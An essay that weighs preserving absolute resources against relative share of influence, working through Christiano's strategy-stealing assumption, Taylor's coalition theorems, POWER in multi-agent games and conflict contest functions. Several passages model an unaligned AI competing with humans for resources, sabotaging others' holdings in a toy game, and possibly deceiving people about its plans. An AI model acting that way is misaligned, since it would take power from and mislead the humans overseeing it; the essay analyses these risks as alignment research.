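# Absolute resources or relative share: which measure of influence to preserve

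## Two measures of influence: the amount held and the share of the total

The influence that a person, a state or an AI system has over the long-run future is usually measured either by the amount of resources it holds or by its share of the resources held by all parties. The choice of measure hardly matters for many purposes, but it does matter for people who are unsure what the long-run future should contain and want to preserve their influence while they put off deciding. They have to choose which measure to preserve, because one can rise while the other falls.

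### Why decide later

The case for waiting starts from uncertainty about values. Suppose a group can put everything it will ever control to one of two uses. It thinks it is equally likely to endorse either one after long reflection, and it counts the one it wouldn't endorse as worthless. If it commits today, it can expect half of the full value. If it waits until it knows which use it endorses, it gets the full value minus whatever it loses in the meantime, so waiting is better as long as it loses less than half. In real cases, the group may never find out, its judgment may get worse while it waits, and the wrong use usually has some value. Each of these lowers the loss at which waiting is still worthwhile, in bad cases to zero.

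The unavoidable part of that loss may be tiny on a cosmic scale. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) calculates that a civilisation starting from Earth could affect at most about 20 billion galaxies, because space is expanding. The volume it could reach shrinks by roughly one part in 5 billion each year, and he puts the absolute loss from a year's delay at three galaxies (the figures are rounded). But he argues that for most purposes the proportion is what matters, so a year's wait makes up for the loss if it improves what the civilisation does in each galaxy by one part in 5 billion.

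Rivals, however, may take resources while the undecided are still thinking. Waiting also requires flexible resources. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, uses the term *flexible influence* for influence over the future whose use the holder can decide later. Savings, spare energy and computing power are flexible. A spacecraft already on its way to a chosen star with a chosen cargo is much less so. In the comments under the post, Christiano suggested that a *principal*, the person or group an AI system acts for, might ask the system for something like making money and then ensuring that the principal stays in control of the company and its profits. "Start a car company" would be too narrow a request. Keeping control matters as much as making the money, because owners can't decide later how to use wealth they no longer control.

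### The strategy-stealing assumption

Christiano's post opens with a world in which unaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its human makers don't share, controls 1% of the resources and humans control the other 99%. It is easy to fear that the AI would turn its 1% into a good deal more. It has a goal already and can pursue it from the first day, while the humans still have to work out what they want. Christiano's hope is that humans nevertheless end up with 99% of the resources of the long-run future, in expectation. (That means on average across the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. A 99% chance of everything and a 1% chance of nothing would qualify.)

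The hope is based on a thought experiment in which the humans divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI, and each group copies whatever the AI does to gain influence. If nothing else distinguishes the groups from the AI, each should do as well as the AI on average, so each of the hundred competitors can expect a hundredth of the total influence. Jessica Taylor had already proved a theorem about coalitions that makes this precise for certain games. In practice the humans could presumably do better than 99 separate imitators, for instance by agreeing to shut the unaligned system down.

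All of this depends on the copying step, which Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption. Under this assumption, whatever an unaligned AI can do to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans can do something analogous and gain a similar amount of flexible influence. The word "flexible" makes the assumption stronger than it looks. An AI that wants only paperclips can start turning steel into paperclips at once, while the humans have to acquire the steel, hold on to it and leave it unused. The assumption implies that doing so puts them at no disadvantage.

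Christiano does not think the assumption is really true, but he considers it a good enough approximation to reason from. He spends most of the post on ways it could fail.

Wei Dai, commenting on the post, found the word "assumption" misleading. Dai read the actual proposal as working towards making the assumption true, which is sensible only if it isn't too hard and if people could then get most of what they really want. Christiano replied that he did mean an assumption, to be used as a premise in arguments of the form "if strategy-stealing holds, this AI would lead to an acceptable outcome". Dai answered that such an argument needs a further premise, because matching a rival's influence doesn't guarantee a good outcome.

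The choice between the two measures is only part of Dai's gap. A group that matches its rivals unit for unit keeps its share, but whether it ends up with enough to do what it wants also depends on the size of the total.

### Amount, total and share

A party's *amount*, *a*, is the absolute quantity of resources it holds, whatever others hold. The *total*, *T*, is the sum of the amounts of all the parties in the comparison. The party's *share*, *s*, is its amount divided by the total. So

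*a = s × T*

and the growth rate of an amount is the growth rate of the share plus the growth rate of the total. (This is exact for continuous growth and close for small yearly percentages. Over longer stretches the growth factors multiply.) If the total grows by 5% a year while a party's share shrinks by 2% a year, the party's amount grows by about 3% a year. It is getting richer and losing ground at the same time, and arithmetic alone can't settle which of those facts deserves the worry.

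Take Christiano's starting point, with humans holding 99 units out of 100, and compare two futures.

| | Total | Human share | Human amount | AI amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 99% | 99 | 1 |
| Future A | 1,000 | 50% | 500 | 500 |
| Future B | 50 | 99% | 49.5 | 0.5 |

In A, the human share falls to about half its old value while the total grows tenfold, so humans end up with about five times their original amount. In B, the share stays the same and the total halves, so the amount halves too. B is therefore better by the share test, but A is better by the amount test, since it leaves humans with about ten times as much as B does.

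People who had resolved to preserve their share would reject A, though it gives them ten times as much as B. People who had resolved to preserve their amount would accept A, along with any other future with a total of 1,000 in which humans held at least 9.9%, because 9.9% of 1,000 is the 99 units they began with. The amount test therefore allows a large loss of share, from 99% to 9.9%. It also has a different weakness if the total is going to fall to 50 whatever anybody does, because no one can then preserve an amount of 99, though they could still preserve a share of 99%.

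When two futures have the same total, the two measures rank them the same way. When the totals differ, the future with the smaller share gives the larger amount if the ratio between the totals, larger to smaller, exceeds the ratio between the shares and the larger total is its own. A's total is twenty times B's, while B's share is only about twice A's, so A gives the larger amount. B would need a total of about 505 units to match it.

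Christiano has been fairly explicit that he cares about the share. The economist Robin Hanson had read him as predicting enormous *agency rents*, the extra that an agent can extract from its principal because the principal cannot monitor it perfectly. Christiano's reply appears in *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, an essay Tom Davidson co-wrote. He argues that ordinary-sized rents would be enough to make AI systems collectively rich. Humans would probably get richer too, much as a rising China makes Americans better off in absolute terms, provided no conflict follows. This still concerns Christiano because people care about "our fraction of influence over the future" as well as their short-term wealth.

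In a footnote, Davidson and his co-author wonder why anyone should care about the fraction of influence rather than the absolute quantity. They guess that the fraction affects the quantity, since influence is zero-sum and resources are finite.

This guess may be the best reason for someone who ultimately wants an amount to protect a share. Let *L* be the resources available in the very long run, and suppose that nothing anyone does now changes *L* and that each party's share of *L* will equal its share of wealth, *s*, at some earlier date. Each party then ends up with *s × L*, so preserving its share preserves its amount. Under these assumptions, the example's ranking by amount reverses. If the 1,000 units and the 50 units are only interim wealth, and the parties later divide a further million units in proportion to it, humans get 500,000 of those units in future A and 990,000 in future B,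 which makes B better by both measures.

So some of the apparent disagreement between amount and share is about whether the total is the final one or an earlier one. Christiano's remark compares a fraction of long-run influence with an absolute level of short-run wealth, which changes both the measure and the date. Both suppositions can also fail, because a war could shrink *L* and early wealth may not convert into later influence at a fixed rate.

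### A share of what, and among whom

An amount is measured in units such as watts. A share also depends on the total it is divided by, and the choice of total can affect the result more than anything else. By Ord's figures, humanity controls about 12 trillion watts of power. This same amount is all the power controlled by any known civilisation, about one ten-thousandth of the planet's full capacity, and a fraction of the starlight in the affectable universe so small that it starts with more than thirty zeros after the decimal point.

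The choice of denominator also determines how quickly amount and share diverge. If the total is measured in money, adjusted for inflation, and grows at 3% a year, it doubles in about 23 years, so a party can lose half its share within a generation without becoming poorer. The total changes far more slowly if it is measured in reachable matter. Ord calculates that the affectable volume takes 50 million years to shrink by 1%, and cosmic expansion by itself need not favour one party over another, so it can reduce everyone's amount without changing their shares. Someone who thinks matter is what ultimately counts can therefore treat the total as nearly fixed and use the two measures interchangeably, at least for natural losses.

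That convenience has limits. Ord's figures assume that the expansion of space will keep accelerating. They also depend on technology, since a civilisation travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would reach about a thousandth as much matter as one travelling at light speed. And any matter that the parties burn or destroy while competing for it is still lost, however slowly the galaxies recede.

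The number of votes someone holds means little without the total, because forty votes are a large majority in a council of fifty and almost nothing in a national election. A group's share can also differ from one resource to another. Humans might own nearly all the money and cast all the votes while AI systems ran most of the computers. A figure like "99% of resources" assumes an exchange rate between money, votes and computers, but no obvious rate exists.

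The relative share also depends on who is counted and how they are grouped. If one of the 99 human groups in the earlier example absorbs the other 98, the human share is still 99%, even though 98 groups now have nothing. If a previously uncounted party arrives with 100 units, the human share drops from 99% to 49.5%, even though no human has lost anything. AI systems are especially hard to classify. A system that faithfully serves its principal adds to the principal's amount, while an unaligned one counts as a separate party, so nobody can calculate the human share without first judging which systems serve their principals.

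One way round this is to count values instead of persons, as Christiano does in an earlier essay, *Machine intelligence and capital*. He treats people and organisations as mixtures of values that may conflict, and says a value "controls" a resource when the resource is being used to serve it. Utilitarianism is a value in this sense, and so is a particular politician's self-interest. In his simplest model, which he calls naive and empirically untenable, today's resources produce tomorrow's for whichever values control them. If every value invested everything, total resources would grow but the shares would never change, so a windfall of 1% of the world's resources would stay 1% for a very long time. In this model, values that spend on the present lose share to those that save.

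Christiano thinks the model fails today mainly because people are the most important resource and nobody can really control the next generation. If machines did the work instead, the world could come much closer to the model.

Counting values affects anyone who plans to decide later what they want. In the 2019 post, Christiano suggests looking only at the part of each party's preferences that concerns the long term. Those who care less than average about the long term then make up a smaller fraction of the total, and unaligned AI may get a one-time advantage, though he expects the competition to continue as before afterwards. Dai thought this too glib. If people would wish, after reflection, that they had given the long term more weight, even a one-time loss could deprive them of much of the future's potential value before they found out that they wanted it.

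Choosing whether to preserve an amount or a share requires evidence about whether one party's larger amount makes another party's amount worth less. It also requires evidence about what changes the total, especially whether the steps a party takes to protect its share make the total grow or shrink. Fairness matters too, because any plan to preserve shares continues an existing division, and someone has to justify that division.

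## What the theorem about coalitions proves, and what it takes for granted

In Christiano's argument, 99 groups of humans copy whatever one unaligned AI does. The argument relies on a theorem by Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher. The theorem's proof is short enough to give in full, and going through it shows what each assumption contributes.

### Taylor's game

Taylor works with *unit-sum games*. Such a game has *n* players, who each choose an action from the same list. It also has a variable *x*, which stands for some fact about the world that the players don't know. Player *i*'s payoff, *sᵢ*, depends on *x* and on everybody's actions, and two rules hold whatever *x* is and whatever the players do:

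- No payoff is negative: *sᵢ ≥ 0*.
- The payoffs add up to one: *s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ = 1*.

The theorems concern *symmetric* games, in which two players who swap actions also swap payoffs and leave everyone else's payoff unchanged. A player's payoff therefore depends on its own action and the others' actions, not on which player it is, so no player has a head start or better technology.

A *coalition* is a set of players who act together, and each player belongs to exactly one. Its policy is a probability distribution over ways of assigning actions to its members. This lets the members randomise jointly, for instance by tossing one coin to decide whether they all go left or all go right. A coalition's payoff is the sum of its members' payoffs, averaged over the randomness in everyone's policies. Taylor looks for policies that secure a good payoff for every possible *x*.

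Taylor's preceding post, *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user's behalf*, has an example of such an *x*. The sun will turn either green or blue in ten years, nobody knows which, and people buy solar panels that absorb one colour or the other. An AI system is buying panels for a user who has no opinion about which colour the sun will turn. If 60% of the panels people buy absorb green, the system can put 60% of the user's budget into green panels and 40% into blue. The user then generates the same percentage of the world's energy under either sun.

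Copying the market fixes the user's percentage of the energy, but the amount still depends on which color the sun turns. Suppose the budget buys ten panels, and each panel yields one unit under the right sun and nothing under the wrong one. The user then gets six units if the sun turns green and four if it turns blue.

### The two theorems

For Theorem 1, Taylor constructs a symmetric unit-sum game, for any number of players and any small *ε*, in which every majority coalition can get at least 1 − *ε* in expectation, which is nearly everything. In this game, the players who chose the most popular action split the whole prize equally. Suppose there are 100 players and 100 possible actions, and 51 players form a coalition. They secretly pick one action at random and all choose it. Each of the 49 outsiders has a 1% chance of picking the same action and would then get at most 1/52 of the prize,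 so all 49 together can expect less than 1%.

In this game a united majority takes almost everything, so no strategy can guarantee 49% of the players much in every symmetric game. Someone who holds a minority of the resources therefore has no general guarantee of preserving that share, and Taylor looks for such guarantees only for majorities.

Theorem 2 supplies one. Let *k* be a whole number greater than one. If a coalition has at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players, then for any given policies of the other players it has a policy that secures an expected payoff of at least (*k* − 1)/*k*, whatever *x* is. The proof goes as follows.

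1. Count the players outside the coalition and call their number *m*. Treat them as a single rival coalition, which changes nothing, since their separate policies add up to one joint policy.
2. The rival has at most 1/*k* of the players, so the coalition is at least *k* − 1 times as big. It can therefore form *k* − 1 blocks of *m* players each. Any members left over can do as they please.
3. Each block draws its actions from the rival's own probability distribution, independently of the other blocks.
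4. There are now *k* groups of *m* players, the rival and its *k* − 1 copies, all acting on the same odds. By symmetry they all have the same expected payoff. Call it *v*.
5. The payoffs add up to one and the leftover players can't get less than zero, so *k × v* is at most one. The rival therefore gets at most 1/*k*, and the coalition gets the rest.

With 99 humans against one AI, *m* is 1 and *k* is 100, so each human is a block and nobody is left over. Suppose the AI builds power stations with a probability of 70% and chip factories with a probability of 30%. Each human independently chooses at random with the same odds, without needing to know which is the better investment. Some of the hundred will do better than others, but beforehand they all have the same prospects, so each has an expected share of 1/100 and the humans together have an expected share of 99%.

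Taylor points out that a small coalition may find it easier to spy on a large one than the reverse, so a large coalition can't count on a shared source of randomness that small ones lack. The majority's strategy in Theorem 1 depends on such a source, because outsiders who learned the chosen action could join in and collect an equal portion. Theorem 2 requires less coordination, since only players within the same block need to randomise together, and a block is no bigger than the rival. The humans must still hide their die rolls until the AI has acted, because the proof assumes that the AI's choice doesn't depend on theirs. An AI that saw the rolls first could pick the best action against them.

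### A majority that gets less than its size

The number *k* has to be whole, so the guarantee moves in steps.

| Coalition's fraction of the players | Complete copies of the rival it can form | Guaranteed payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 65% | 1 | 50% |
| 70% | 2 | 66.7% |
| 80% | 4 | 80% |
| 93% | 13 | 92.9% |
| 99% | 99 | 99% |

A coalition with 65% of the players can make one copy of its 35% rival, but the remaining 30% isn't enough for another, so the theorem guarantees the coalition no more than half. This shortfall hardly matters when the rival is small.

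Stuart Armstrong, also an AI alignment researcher, showed that no proof can close the gap, by finding symmetric games in which a majority does no better than Taylor's minimum. He used zero-sum games, where the payoffs add up to zero instead of one and a coalition loses if its total is negative. The simplest version, from the comments on his post, has five players who each choose red or blue. Everyone who chose the more popular colour pays a dollar, and those who chose the other colour split the money equally.

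Two of the players form a pair in which one always picks red and the other picks blue. The remaining three form a coalition with a clear majority.

| What the three choose | Who wins | The pair's result | The three's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All blue | The one red player | +$3 | −$3 |
| Two blue, one red | The two red players | +$0.50 | −$0.50 |

Swapping the colours gives the same results, so the three lose whatever they do, even if they see the pair's choices first. If two of the three copy the pair, they earn 50 cents between them, but the third must then pick one of the colours, which makes that colour the popular one. The third player loses a dollar, which pays for both pairs' gains.

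Adding a dollar to every payoff and dividing by five turns this into a unit-sum game. The three players, who make up 60% of the group, then get exactly 50% of the total payoff, which is the minimum in Theorem 2. Versions of the game with more colours reach the minimum for majorities of other sizes.

Size is not a disadvantage in itself, since with seven players and two colours, a coalition of four beats a coalition of three. The problem in the five-player game is the player left over. The equivalent outside the game is a group that can't do much with what remains after it has matched its rival. If 30 players could always get 30/35 of what 35 players get, the coalition with 65% would be safe at 65%. The steps matter where size brings an extra advantage, and they matter least in Christiano's example, where the rival has only 1%.

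### Knowing what to copy

The blocks in the proof draw from the rival's probability distribution, so somebody has to know it. Taylor considers this a major problem. How to gain resources depends on circumstances such as location, and an action that works for one party may be useless to another elsewhere. Taylor therefore suggests interpreting each "action" as a way of turning one's circumstances into a strategy, but it isn't obvious how to extract this from another agent's behaviour and apply it to one's own situation.

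If the coalition knows *x* and the list of actions is finite, John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that one fixed policy secures the same minimum against every policy the rival might use. The coalition then wouldn't have to watch the rival, but it would have to work out that policy, which could be far harder than copying in a complicated game.

The difficulty is worse when the rival knows *x* and the coalition doesn't. Taylor's game rules this out, because no policy in it can depend on *x*. Suppose an AI has worked out which colour the sun will turn and buys only the right panels. People who know only that it is as likely to buy green as blue would copy it by tossing coins, and about half of them would buy panels that never produce anything.

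Christiano and Wei Dai argued over a practical version of this in the comments under Christiano's 2019 post. Dai worried that people might not understand a complex or subtle strategy and so would be unable to steal it. Christiano replied that the AI system people deploy would value resources in a way that reflects everything unaligned AIs know about which resources will be useful. If alignment researchers can build such a system, its users don't have to understand the rival's plan, but the theorem doesn't show how to build one.

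*Disentangling Perspectives On Strategy-Stealing in AI Safety* (2021) is more critical of the whole approach. The name "strategy-stealing" comes from an argument about two-player games such as gomoku (five-in-a-row). If the second player had a guaranteed win, the first could make any opening move and then use that strategy, so both would win, which is impossible. Unlike this argument, which doesn't identify the strategy, Taylor's proof shows players what to do, but only if they already know their rival's policy. According to the 2021 post, an AI may have options that humans lack, and it may deceive them about its plans. Overcoming both obstacles would mean solving most of what people usually call the alignment problem. The post concludes that Taylor's theorems give rather weak support to Christiano's broader picture. That seems fair. The objections don't invalidate the proof, but they make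 it doubtful that a contest between humans and a more capable AI is anything like symmetric.

### Payoffs that always add up to one

Even if the contest were perfectly symmetric and the rival's policy were public, the theorem couldn't settle whether to preserve a share or an amount, because Taylor defines payoffs as shares. The payoffs add up to one whether everyone's resources grow tenfold or a war destroys nine-tenths of everything, so growth and destruction can't appear in anybody's payoff.

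An invented, deliberately extreme example shows how much this can hide. Each of 100 parties starts with ten units and can either build or sabotage. Building increases the builder's holdings by 1%. A saboteur gains nothing but destroys 2% of what every other party holds (with several saboteurs, each destroys 2% of what the others have left). One party is an AI, which chooses sabotage, and the other 99 are humans.

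| | Total afterwards | Human share | Human amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| The humans build | 990 | 98.99% | 980 |
| The humans copy the AI | 135 | 99% | 134 |

Copying achieves the 99% that the theorem guarantees. Building falls 0.01 percentage points short of that but leaves the humans with about seven times as many resources, so only someone who cared about nothing but the share would copy.

The copying step works without a fixed total. Suppose payoffs are in units instead of shares, and the game is still symmetric with no negative payoffs. Each block's expected payoff then equals the rival's, so the coalition's is at least *k* − 1 times the rival's. In the example, the copying humans end up with 99 times what the AI has. The unit-sum rule only converts this ratio into a fraction of a fixed prize. With or without the rule, the proof doesn't guarantee the coalition a minimum number of units,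 which is what someone who wants to preserve an amount would be looking for.

Taylor deliberately left out the total. *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user's behalf* separates the question of whether anyone will be able to settle space from the question of who will hold the power if someone can. Taylor expects humans' percentage of cosmic resources to be close to their percentage of power when settlement begins, provided that nothing like a severe nuclear winter rules out settlement for everyone. The post then concentrates on the balance of power, because Taylor considers this most of the alignment problem and expects the risk of losing everything to be easier to deal with afterwards.

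Treating the total as fixed is reasonable if the actions that decide the balance of power have little effect on it. There are arguments that the long-run total is nearly fixed, which would make the simplification mostly harmless, but Wei Dai has described games with a variable total in which it fails badly. Either way, the assumption needs a justification from outside the theorem.

### From a share of influence to a share of value

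*Disentangling Perspectives On Strategy-Stealing in AI Safety* points out that Christiano's model also treats influence and achievable value as roughly proportional, so humans with 99% of flexible influence can achieve 99% of the value they could have achieved if everyone had been aligned with them. According to the post, whether that is acceptable is a question for moral philosophy, and Christiano simply assumes that it is.

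The value a group gets may be more or less than proportional to its share of influence. A group that wants only to live comfortably on one planet might get nearly all the value it cares about from a tiny share. A group that mainly wants nobody anywhere to build something terrible could hold 99% of the influence and still lose most of what it values if the party with the remaining 1% builds it. The guarantee in Theorem 2 is therefore much more than the first group needs and may be worth very little to the second.

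The 99% is also a fraction of the value still possible. In future B of the earlier example, the humans keep their share while the total halves, so if value is proportional to resources, they can achieve only 49.5% of what was possible at the start.

### When one party's power is another's loss

Jacob Stavrianos and Alex Turner took a different approach in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (2021). Their POWER measures how well an agent could do on average across the many goals it might have. It is therefore a natural measure for people who haven't decided what they want, and it is close to Christiano's flexible influence.

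For an agent acting alone, the calculation takes each possible goal, finds the action that serves it best, and averages the resulting rewards over the goals. With other agents around, the reward from an action depends on what they do as well. Someone on a team project can achieve almost anything if the teammates follow orders, and very little if they spend the meeting smashing the laptop. Stavrianos and Turner therefore hold the other players' strategies fixed and let the agent choose its best reply for each goal:

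*POWERᵢ = E[max over b of fᵢ(t, b)]*

Here *t* is the goal that player *i* turns out to have, *b* is an action, and *fᵢ* is the reward player *i* can expect from that action given the others' strategies. *E* is the average over the possible goals.

They then consider constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same number *c*. (A unit-sum game is the case where *c* is one and no reward is negative.) They prove that the players' POWER adds up to at least *c*, and to exactly *c* only when the players are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that each is already making its best reply to the others. A player's best reply does at least as well as its current strategy, so its POWER is at least as large as its actual expected reward, and larger only if the player could have done better. Since the actual expected rewards add up to *c*, the players' POWER must add up to at least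 that much.

Rock-paper-scissors for a prize of one unit, with ties splitting the prize, makes a small example.

| Strategies | First player's POWER | Second player's POWER | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always play rock | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| First always plays rock, second plays at random | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Both play at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Each player wins half a unit on average in every row, but the amount each could have won changes. Against an opponent who always plays rock, anyone can win the whole prize by playing paper. When the second player starts to randomise, the first loses that opportunity, while the second's own POWER doesn't change. As Stavrianos explained in the comments, playing better lowers the opponents' POWER rather than raising the player's own.

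Even with a fixed prize, one party's gain in power must be another's loss only when all players are making their best replies. Among weaker players, one can gain power without another losing it, because everyone could exploit someone else's mistakes. Stavrianos and Turner suggest that POWER becomes scarcer as agents grow more capable. If they are right, a party could lose much of its power without losing any resources, because its rivals stopped making mistakes.

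Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, objected in the comments that on this definition the players collectively have more power the worse they all play. He proposed measuring "useful power", a player's share of the total power in a zero-sum game. Turner thought it misleading to force a quantity whose total varies into one with a constant total. In rock-paper-scissors, Kokotajlo's measure gives each player half of the total in both the first row and the last, so neither has lost anything. By Turner's measure, each has lost half their power. This is again a choice between share and amount, now applied to power itself. Kokotajlo's measure matches what the players win in those two rows. Turner's counts the loss of an opportunity that was real but would have lasted only as long as the opponent kept playing rock.

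The formalism is about rewards, and Turner has since added a note to the copy on his own site warning that treating reward functions as an AI's goals can seriously distort one's understanding of how AI works. This warning counts against reading the theorem as a forecast of what trained AI systems will do, though it doesn't affect the mathematics.

Stavrianos and Turner rely on a constant sum much as Taylor relies on a unit sum. They suspect that at the other extreme, in games where all players have the same rewards, every player can have as much POWER as in its own best case at once. A follow-up, *Game-theoretic Alignment in terms of Attainable Utility*, treats the two extremes as limiting cases and hypothesises a more general relationship between how well the players' interests align and how scarce POWER is. When a reader asked whether scarcity holds outside constant-sum games, Stavrianos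 called it a conjecture. The reader was thinking of real life, where a new idea can give people options that nobody had before.

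## Models of rivalry: when only a share counts and when an amount is enough

In Taylor's games, everyone competes for the same prize, which nobody can enlarge. Few resources are quite like that. Whether a rival's gain hurts a party depends on what the party wants its resources for and whether the rival can use its own resources to take the party's.

### What the resources are for

Suppose 100 plots of land come up for sale, nobody can make any more land, and each bidder gets plots in proportion to what it spends:

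*plots = 100 × own spending ÷ everyone's spending*

When something is in fixed supply, the amount a party can buy depends only on its share of total spending. A party that spends 10 units out of 100 gets ten plots of land. If every budget doubles, prices double and the party still gets ten. If its own budget doubles while everyone else's quadruples, it spends 20 units out of 380 and gets about five.

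But the relevant share is a party's share of spending on that particular good, which can differ a lot from its share of wealth. A party with 1% of the world's wealth can have all the land if nobody else wants any. Christiano's suggestion to compare only the part of each party's preferences that concerns the long term fits this, since people won't use the money they spend on present comforts to bid for distant galaxies.

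Meeting a need with a threshold depends on the amount a group has, not its share. A group that requires 40 units for food, shelter and safety has enough with 4% of 1,000 units and too little with 60% of 50. Most needs have no sharp threshold but have diminishing returns, meaning that each extra unit adds less than the one before. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1997) wrote that the same increase in resources usually brings greater benefits to those who are worse off. One common model lets each doubling of the amount add one point of value. Going from 1 unit to 1,024 then adds ten points, and the next 1,024 units add only one. On this scale, halving a party's share always removes one point, which doubling the total restores.

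Other values rise in proportion to resources. Someone who wants as many happy lives as possible, and thinks that twice the matter supports twice as many, values an amount *a* at *c × a*, or *c × s × T*, where *c* is a constant. If the total is fixed, amount is proportional to share, so the two measures rank plans the same way. They also do so if the total is unknown, provided that the choice of plan doesn't affect the total and the share doesn't vary with it.

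That last condition is easy to miss. Suppose the total is equally likely to turn out to be 100 or 900. One plan secures 60% of the small total or 20% of the large one, and another secures 40% of either. Both give an average share of 40%, but the first yields 120 units on average and the second 200. (Taylor's Theorem 2 avoids this problem when the total depends only on the unknown fact *x*, because it guarantees the share separately for each value of *x*.)

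In the earlier example, humans hold 50% of 1,000 units in future A and 99% of 50 units in future B. How the two futures compare depends on what the humans want.

| What the humans want | Future A | Future B |
|---|---|---|
| Land, from an auction of 100 plots | 50 plots | 99 plots |
| At least 40 units | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| One point of value per doubling | 9.0 points | 5.6 points |
| Value in proportion to resources | 500 | 49.5 |

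People who are putting off the decision don't know which row describes them. If they insist on B and turn out to have the values in the last row, they lose nine-tenths of what they could have had. If they accept A and turn out to want land, they lose about half. This is some reason to lean towards the amount, but only with these numbers and only if the AI that holds the other half of A leaves the humans' half alone.

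### Positional goods

Land at auction is scarce, but a plot is equally useful to its owner no matter who else has one. Other goods lose some of their value when other people get more of them. The economist Fred Hirsch called these *positional goods* in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), which the philosopher Devon Cass credits as the original discussion. Harry Brighouse's *More on Positional Goods* (2004) defines them as goods whose absolute value to their possessors depends on the possessors' place in the distribution of the good. Brighouse and Adam Swift used the same definition in their 2006 paper.

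A degree is the usual example of a positional good. If an employer hires the best-qualified of ten applicants and all ten study for another year, their ranking stays the same and nobody's chance of getting the job improves, though they may still have learned something worth knowing. Education is therefore positional as a way of getting a job and largely non-positional as a way of understanding the world. Many other goods that people describe as simply one or the other are also positional for some purposes and largely non-positional for others.

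Rank differs from share, so where only rank matters, preserving a share can be both unnecessary and insufficient. Someone with 40% of a good, against rivals with 35% and 25%, is in first place. If the three shares become 34%, 33% and 33%, that person has lost share but is still first. If they become 45%, 50% and 5%, that person drops to second despite gaining share.

Even people who care only about amounts have a reason to care how positional goods are distributed, because a person's place in the distribution affects how well off that person is. *Priority and Position* grants the egalitarians it discusses that anyone who attaches moral importance to people's absolute well-being therefore has a reason to equalise shares of these goods.

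How much this matters for the long-run future depends on how many of the things people will want are positional. A wish for happy lives in one galaxy isn't frustrated by happy lives in the next, but a wish to have the grandest civilisation is frustrated by a grander one elsewhere. The political theorist James Read (2012), in *Is Power Zero-Sum or Variable-Sum?*, points out that even a desire for superiority doesn't always require a loser. If A thinks himself better than B, B thinks herself better than A, and nothing forces them to settle it, both have what they want. Read expects such motives to vary in strength with circumstances, and surveys and experiments give some idea of how strong they are.

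### Contests in which rivals can take resources

Having enough of a resource helps a party only if it can keep it. Economists study this problem with *contest functions*, formulas that turn rivals' efforts into their chances of winning or their portions of a prize. *Economics of Conflict* (2006) describes them as "technologies of conflict" and compares them to production functions, which relate a factory's inputs to its output. The formulas matter even when no one fights, because parties also arm themselves to deter and to bargain.

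The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared two families of these functions. In the older one, which comes from Gordon Tullock, success depends on the ratio between the two sides' efforts, *a* and *b*:

*p = aᵐ ÷ (aᵐ + bᵐ)*

Here *p* is the first side's chance of winning, and *m* sets how heavily an advantage counts. If *m* is 1, each side's chance equals its share of the total effort. In Hirshleifer's alternative, success depends on the difference between the efforts:

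*p = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−k(a − b)))*

The constant *k* sets how decisive a gap of a given size is. The table gives the stronger side's chance of winning in three contests.

| Efforts | Ratio form, *m* = 1 | Ratio form, *m* = 2 | Difference form, *k* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 against 40 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| 600 against 400 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| 600 against 580 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

In the ratio form, the odds stay the same when both sides grow tenfold, so a party that keeps its share keeps its chance of winning. This holds for every value of *m*, although the chance equals the share only when *m* is 1.

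In the difference form, the same growth cuts the weaker side's chance of winning from 45% to 12%, even though its share stays at 40%. To keep its old chance, it would need 580 units against 600, a share of 49%. If it kept only its original 40 units against 600, it would win about 6% of the time in the simplest ratio contest and 0.4% of the time in the difference contest. Under the difference form, then, the weaker side would need to track the gap between the two sides' amounts, which neither its share nor its own amount measures.

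The simplest ratio form gives the unaligned AI a 1% chance of winning everything from Christiano's starting point of 99 units against 1. The difference form with *k* = 0.01 gives it a 27% chance, which falls below one in ten thousand if both sides grow tenfold. The last two figures depend on the units as well as the formula, because a gap of 98 may be trivial in one contest and overwhelming in another. Applying the difference form to a real contest would require knowing how large a gap is decisive.

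Hirshleifer expects the ratio form to apply in near-ideal conditions, with a uniform battlefield, full information and weapons that never lose their effectiveness. The difference form suits conflicts in which the losers have places to hide, information is poor, and the victors get tired or distracted. In the difference form, an extra unit of effort is also most valuable when the two sides are level. He thinks this matches military experience, where going from slightly smaller than the enemy to slightly larger brings an enormous gain. In the ratio form, returns start to diminish before the sides are level, if they ever increase at all. When *m* is 3, for example, they diminish once a side has a one-third chance of winning.

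A side that doesn't fight loses everything in the ratio form if its opponent makes any effort, but it keeps part of the prize in the difference form. Against an effort of 100, it keeps 2% if *k* is 0.04 and 12% if *k* is 0.02. Hirshleifer finds the difference form's result more realistic, since even an unopposed conqueror has to spend resources on locating and extracting the spoils.

Peace is therefore possible in the difference form but not in the ratio form. Suppose two parties each value a prize at 100 units and neither makes any effort, so each gets half. In the ratio form, the smallest effort by one party would raise its share from half to the whole, so peace can't last. In the difference form with *k* = 0.04, the first unit of effort uses up one unit of value and gains at most one, so neither party has a reason to start.

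Submission can be rational too. In another of Hirshleifer's examples, one party values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The first commits about 66 units. The second commits none but still gets 6.7% of the prize, and any resistance would use up more than it gained. That outcome could be enough for a party that needs only a small amount, but not for one that needs a fixed share of the prize.

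Cubel and Sanchez-Pages (2015), in *An axiomatization of difference-form contest success functions*, later derived the difference form from general principles, so it has a foundation beyond Hirshleifer's military examples. But axioms cannot determine which form describes a particular conflict. Both formulas use the resources each side commits, and a rich party whose wealth is tied up elsewhere may have very little to commit. This is another reason for people who are waiting to keep their influence flexible.

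### The dispute over relative gains

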